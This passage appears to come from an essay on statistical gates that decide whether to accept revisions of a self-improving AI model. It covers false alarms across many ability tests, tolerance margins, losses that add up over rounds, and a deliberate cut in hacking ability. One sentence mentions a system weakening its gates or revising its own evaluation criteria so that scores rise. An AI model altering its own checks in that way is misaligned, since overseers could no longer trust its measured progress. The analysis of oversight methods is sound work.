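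They propose accepting a change only if it passes two tests. The new version's error on validation data must be lower than the current version's by at least 2e + τ, where e is the largest likely error in measuring either version and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The new family of rules must also lie within a larger family of limited VC dimension, which the developer fixes in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30% and can't go below 10%, a τ of 1 point allows at most 20 changes.

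This works only if the program can't weaken the gates. Pu and colleagues likewise warn that when a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the test measures.

### Checking for a loss on any ability

Even with a complete list of abilities, it is hard to establish that none of them fell. Suppose a revision changes nothing, and a developer checks 20 abilities with independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is

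1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A developer who rejects every revision that sets off an alarm will therefore reject most of the harmless ones. The positive manifold doesn't solve this problem, because false alarms come from random variation in which questions are chosen and how the model answers them.

The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test less sensitive. Suppose both versions answer about 70% of questions correctly, and each gets a separate sample of 1,000. At the 5% level, the developer concludes that the ability has fallen if the new version scores at least 3.4 points lower. With 20 tests, the level becomes 0.25% and the threshold rises to 5.8 points. The chance of detecting a real loss of 4 points then falls from 62% to 20%.

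In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) had models that failed a task write a short reflection on their mistake and try again. Training rewarded the reflection if the second attempt succeeded. All ten trained models improved on their target task, which was either calling software functions or writing equations. One model's first-attempt success rate on equations rose from 6.0% to 34.9%. The researchers also tested each model on four general benchmarks before and after training, which gave 40 comparisons, and concluded that there was minimal forgetting.

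Of the 40 scores on these benchmarks, 23 fell, 10 rose and 7 stayed the same. Every model fell on at least one benchmark, so none of the ten dominates its predecessor on measured scores. But most of the changes are too small to take seriously. Scores fell by 0.2 points on average, and only three fell by more than 1 point. The largest fall, from 84.2% to 82.1%, was on a benchmark with about 1,300 questions, where chance alone can easily produce a difference of 1 or 2 points. More scores fell than rose, which may reflect a slight general loss, but the comparisons aren't independent because each model contributes four. Requiring strict dominance would have ruled out all ten models because of differences that are mostly indistinguishable from zero.

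### Margins and what they cost

A tolerance margin, ε, makes the requirement achievable. No finite test can show that an ability didn't fall at all, but a developer can show that it probably didn't fall by more than ε, which is what Lin's gate requires. If both versions have a 70% success rate and are tested on separate samples, the developer needs about 9,000 questions per version to have a 90% chance of confirming, at the 5% level, that an unchanged ability fell by less than 2 percentage points. A margin of 1 point requires four times as many.

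Giving both versions the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If about 7% of answers change between right and wrong, as in Cho and colleagues' medical experiment, roughly 1,500 questions are enough for the 2-point margin.

With 20 abilities, a harmless revision has to pass 20 of these tests. If the tests are independent and it has a 90% chance of passing each one, it has only a 12% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 90% requires a 99.5% chance on each test, which takes about twice as many questions.

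Margins also permit losses that add up. If an ability may drop by up to 1 point each round, it can drop by 30 points over 30 rounds without breaking the rule. Lin calculates that if the strategies that raise the target lower a protected ability by μ per round on average, the expected loss after T rounds is μT. A loss of 0.3 points per round would be very hard to detect in a single comparison, but it adds up to 15 points over 50 rounds.

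One solution is to compare every version with both the original and its immediate predecessor, using the same margin for each. Apart from measurement error, no ability can then fall below its original level by more than the margin. But this protects only the original level, so an ability that rises from 50% to 80% could still slip back to 50% over many rounds.

Comparing each ability with its best score so far would protect later gains too, but this standard can be impossible to meet. If one version scored 80 and 50 on two abilities and another scored 50 and 80, a new version would have to score 80 on both, which no version has done and which may not be possible. The best of many noisy scores is also likely to be too high, like the peaks in Lin's experiments, so the rule would tend to reject versions that had lost nothing. A developer could measure each best score again on new questions before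 using it as a standard.

### A deliberate loss

All these rules assume that more of every ability is better, but a developer may want a model to lose one. Suppose a company removes material about cyberattacks from a language model's training data to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%. A gate that allowed this score to fall by at most 2 points would reject the change.

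Whether the change makes the model worse depends on who is judging. A security team that uses the model to find flaws in its own software now has a tool that fails 20% of the test instead of 10%. A regulator worried about attacks by criminals may see the same difference as an improvement. If no other ability changed, the version without the cyberattack material is dominated for the security team and dominant for the regulator, even if they agree on every measurement.

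The choice of baseline also matters. If the company's previous model scored 30% on the test, the new one is much better at hacking than its predecessor, even after the company deliberately reduced that ability. A regulator who wants models to be less capable of hacking could approve of removing the material and still consider the new model worse than the old one in this respect.
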